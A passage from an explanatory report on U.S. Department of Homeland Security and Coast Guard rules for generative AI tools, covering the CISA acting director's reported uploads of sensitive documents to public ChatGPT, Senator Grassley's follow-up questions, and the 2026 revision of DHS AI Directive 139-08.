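Products from large AI vendors soon returned through government channels. In December 2025, the U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 498/25* (2025) opened two more tools to all personnel: GenAI.mil, which then offered Google's Gemini, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which members could use on desktops and government phones. The subject line calls the tools "government developed", while the message praises GenAI.mil for bringing in "the latest available commercial model". Both descriptions fit McCord's definition, because members reach the commercial model through a government platform.

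In the same message, DHS required every user, including contractors, to read the Rules of Behavior in full and complete one course on privacy and one on cybersecurity. These closely match the two general courses that DHS required in 2023. The message does not list a course on generative AI, which DHS also required in 2023.

By July 2026, the advice on sensitive data had become confusing. A MyCG article called DHSChat the "mandatory, and safest, choice" for such data, but further down it also recommended two other tools. A Coast Guard member with an investigation file would have been safest using DHSChat, since both passages allowed it.

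MyCG also told members to expect ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon added a version named ChatGPT Mil in August after months of security testing, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Coast Guard members should therefore have regained a form of ChatGPT about 15 months after McCord's memo. The Pentagon has approved this version for unclassified work, not just for public information.

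### The acting director's use of ChatGPT

CISA helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure against hackers. Madhu Gottumukkala, a former chief information officer of South Dakota, became its acting director in May 2025, the same month as McCord's memo.

On January 27, 2026, Politico reported, citing four unnamed DHS officials, that he had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA's director of public affairs, Marci McCarthy, confirmed part of the story and disputed another part in a statement. The table compares the two accounts as TechRepublic reported them.

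| Question | DHS officials, through Politico | CISA's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Did he have permission to use ChatGPT? | Yes. Three officials said he had asked for it himself soon after arriving in May | Yes, under a temporary exception "granted to some employees" |
| What did he upload? | Contracting documents marked "for official use only", none of them classified | No answer reported |
| When? | Security sensors detected the uploads in August. One official said there were several alerts in the first week of that month | He last used ChatGPT in mid-July |
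| Did DHS review the matter? | Yes. Two officials said the review reached the department level | No answer reported |

Both sides agree that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT. One official told Politico that he had "forced CISA's hand" and then abused the access, while McCarthy called his use "short-term and limited". IBTimes UK's *DHS investigates Head of US Cyber Defence Agency Gottumukkala* adds that the office of CISA's chief information officer granted the exception. This detail is less certain than the exception itself because the article is a second-hand account of Politico's report.

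The dates given by CISA and the officials are harder to reconcile. Both could be right if the software flagged the July uploads weeks late, for instance because it scanned old records, though such alerts are supposed to catch leaks quickly. Otherwise, either CISA or the officials have the date wrong. A log of the alerts would probably settle the question. The date matters because uploads in August might have fallen outside the exception, and CISA has not said publicly when the exception ended.

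The 2023 rules barred even approved staff from using the tools with anything marked "for official use only", so permission to use ChatGPT would not necessarily have covered these documents, though the exception may have been broader. McCarthy said he had used ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", but TechRepublic's account does not describe them. If the officials are right, the controls could detect an upload but did not prevent it.

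Gottumukkala may also have had an approved alternative in DHSChat. By June 2025, the Coast Guard allowed material marked "for official use only" in DHSChat. He could have uploaded the documents there if he had access and the same data rules applied at CISA.

It is not known whether the uploads did any harm. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI may use uploaded information to improve its answers to other people, and that ChatGPT had more than 800 million active users. The user count overstates the danger, because those users cannot browse each other's files. One of them could see the contents only if OpenAI trained a model on the documents and the model repeated them. The more immediate problem is that an outside company received government contracting documents and may have kept copies.

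According to the officials, Gottumukkala reviewed the uploads with senior DHS staff, and McCord helped assess the possible damage. McCord had introduced the ban, and the uploads were made under an exception to it. Gottumukkala also met CISA's chief information officer, Robert Costello, and its chief counsel to discuss how to handle such material.

When sensitive unclassified information is exposed, DHS policy requires an investigation and a decision on whether to discipline anyone. Possible penalties range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. DHS does not appear to have published any findings or announced a penalty.

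### Senator Grassley's questions

Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on February 5, 2026. The letter, Grassley (2026), takes its account of the case from Politico, so it does not independently confirm the uploads. Grassley put eight questions and asked for answers by February 19. He wanted to know:

- whether Politico's allegations were accurate, one by one
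- why Gottumukkala had sought permission to use the public version of ChatGPT, and on what basis he got it
- what the "short-term and limited" scope was meant to be, and how he had actually used the tool
- what guidance he had received about that scope
- which documents he had uploaded, with copies
- what the internal review had found, in an unredacted copy
- whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents, and if not, why not
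- whether he was still using public ChatGPT for government business or planned to

The request to compare the permitted scope with the actual use addresses the weakest part of CISA's reply. McCarthy had called the exception limited without stating the limits, so nobody outside the government could tell whether Gottumukkala had kept to them. The question about OpenAI is more practical, since asking the company to delete the files would have been an obvious way to limit the damage.

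Neither Grassley nor CISA appears to have published an answer. On February 26, a week after the deadline, DHS moved Gottumukkala to its headquarters as director of strategic implementation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reported that Nick Andersen, CISA's top cybersecurity official, would replace him as acting director.

DHS did not present the move as a punishment for the uploads. A DHS official told Cybersecurity Dive that Gottumukkala had done "a remarkable job in a thankless task". He had also been involved in several other controversies, including a dispute with Costello, whom he removed from his post hours before losing his own. It is unclear whether the uploads or any of these controversies led to the move.

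### Commercial products elsewhere in DHS

The day after Politico's report, DHS published an inventory of the commercial AI products that it was using. Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*, an article republished from MIT Technology Review, found several generative AI products in it:

| Product | Use listed by DHS |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Chat | First drafts and summaries of long reports |
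| Poolside | Coding |
| Google's Flow, which includes the video generator Veo 3 | Editing images, videos or other public affairs material |
| Adobe Firefly | The same public affairs work |

DHS estimated that it had between 100 and 1,000 licences for the Google and Adobe tools. The list shows that DHS kept using products from commercial AI companies after the ban. In 2023, Hysen had recommended ChatGPT for some of the work that DHS later did with Copilot Chat.

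The article does not identify which editions DHS was using. They may have been government editions, which McCord's definition would probably allow, or DHS may have made exceptions for particular offices. DHS does not appear to have published a department-wide rule on government editions of commercial products. It probably allows at least some of them, given the inventory and the Coast Guard's orders, but this evidence does not establish that employees may use every government edition a vendor offers.

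Public affairs videos also raise a problem that the 2025 ban does little to address. Keeping prompts on secure systems protects the information staff enter, but the public may still mistake an AI-generated video for real footage. Adobe offers a watermark to identify AI-generated videos, but it can disappear when someone uploads the video to another site. Government Technology reports that it remains impossible to verify whether DHS used AI to make any particular video.

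### Directive 139-08 and its 2026 revision

The general rules on AI are in Directive 139-08, which DHS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It covers how DHS buys, tests and operates AI of all kinds, and how it reports incidents. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* lists the uses that it bans. Staff may not:

- rely on AI output as the sole basis for a law enforcement action, a civil enforcement action or the denial of government benefits
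- use AI to make or support decisions based on unlawful or improper consideration of characteristics such as race, religion or disability
- use AI for unlawful or improper large-scale surveillance
- share department data with third parties who will use it in ways that break the law or government policy

These bans also apply to chatbots. For example, an ICE officer can use DHSChat to summarise a case file but cannot make an arrest based solely on the summary. The ban on sharing data applies less clearly to Gottumukkala's reported uploads, because it depends on what the recipient does with the data. The handling rules for material marked "for official use only" apply more directly.

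DHS revised the directive, effective September 2026. Wilkinson describes the new version as mostly in line with the old one and mentions no new rule on generative AI or on government editions, so McCord's memo probably still governs the public chatbots.

Under the revision, DHS must share its custom-built code, models and related data across the department and the rest of the government, and release AI code as open-source software. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the possible gain in transparency but warned that a component could use a model for a mission other than the one it was reviewed for. For instance, a privacy analysis of a tool that summarises training manuals would be of little help in judging the privacy risks of using it on asylum files.

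The most disputed change is the chief AI officer's new power to waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans. A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy", so the officer can lift restrictions that DHS imposed on itself but cannot permit something that a statute forbids. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called this a loophole because a capable officer could always write a justification that explained away any conflict with other policies.

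Her objection matters most where the directive uses words like "improper", which are open to interpretation. The revision keeps the ban on improper large-scale surveillance, but in the same month ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud in advance. An ICE spokesperson said the agency would check any AI used under the contract against the directive. With a waiver, ICE could go ahead even if the check found a conflict with one of the department's bans.

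Bowman also objected that a waiver has no expiry date and that DHS does not have to tell Congress or the public about it. Gottumukkala got his exception before the waiver power existed, and it concerned access to a blocked tool, not the directive. But his case shows why notice matters, because the public learned of the exception about eight months after he reportedly asked for it, and only because officials spoke to a reporter.
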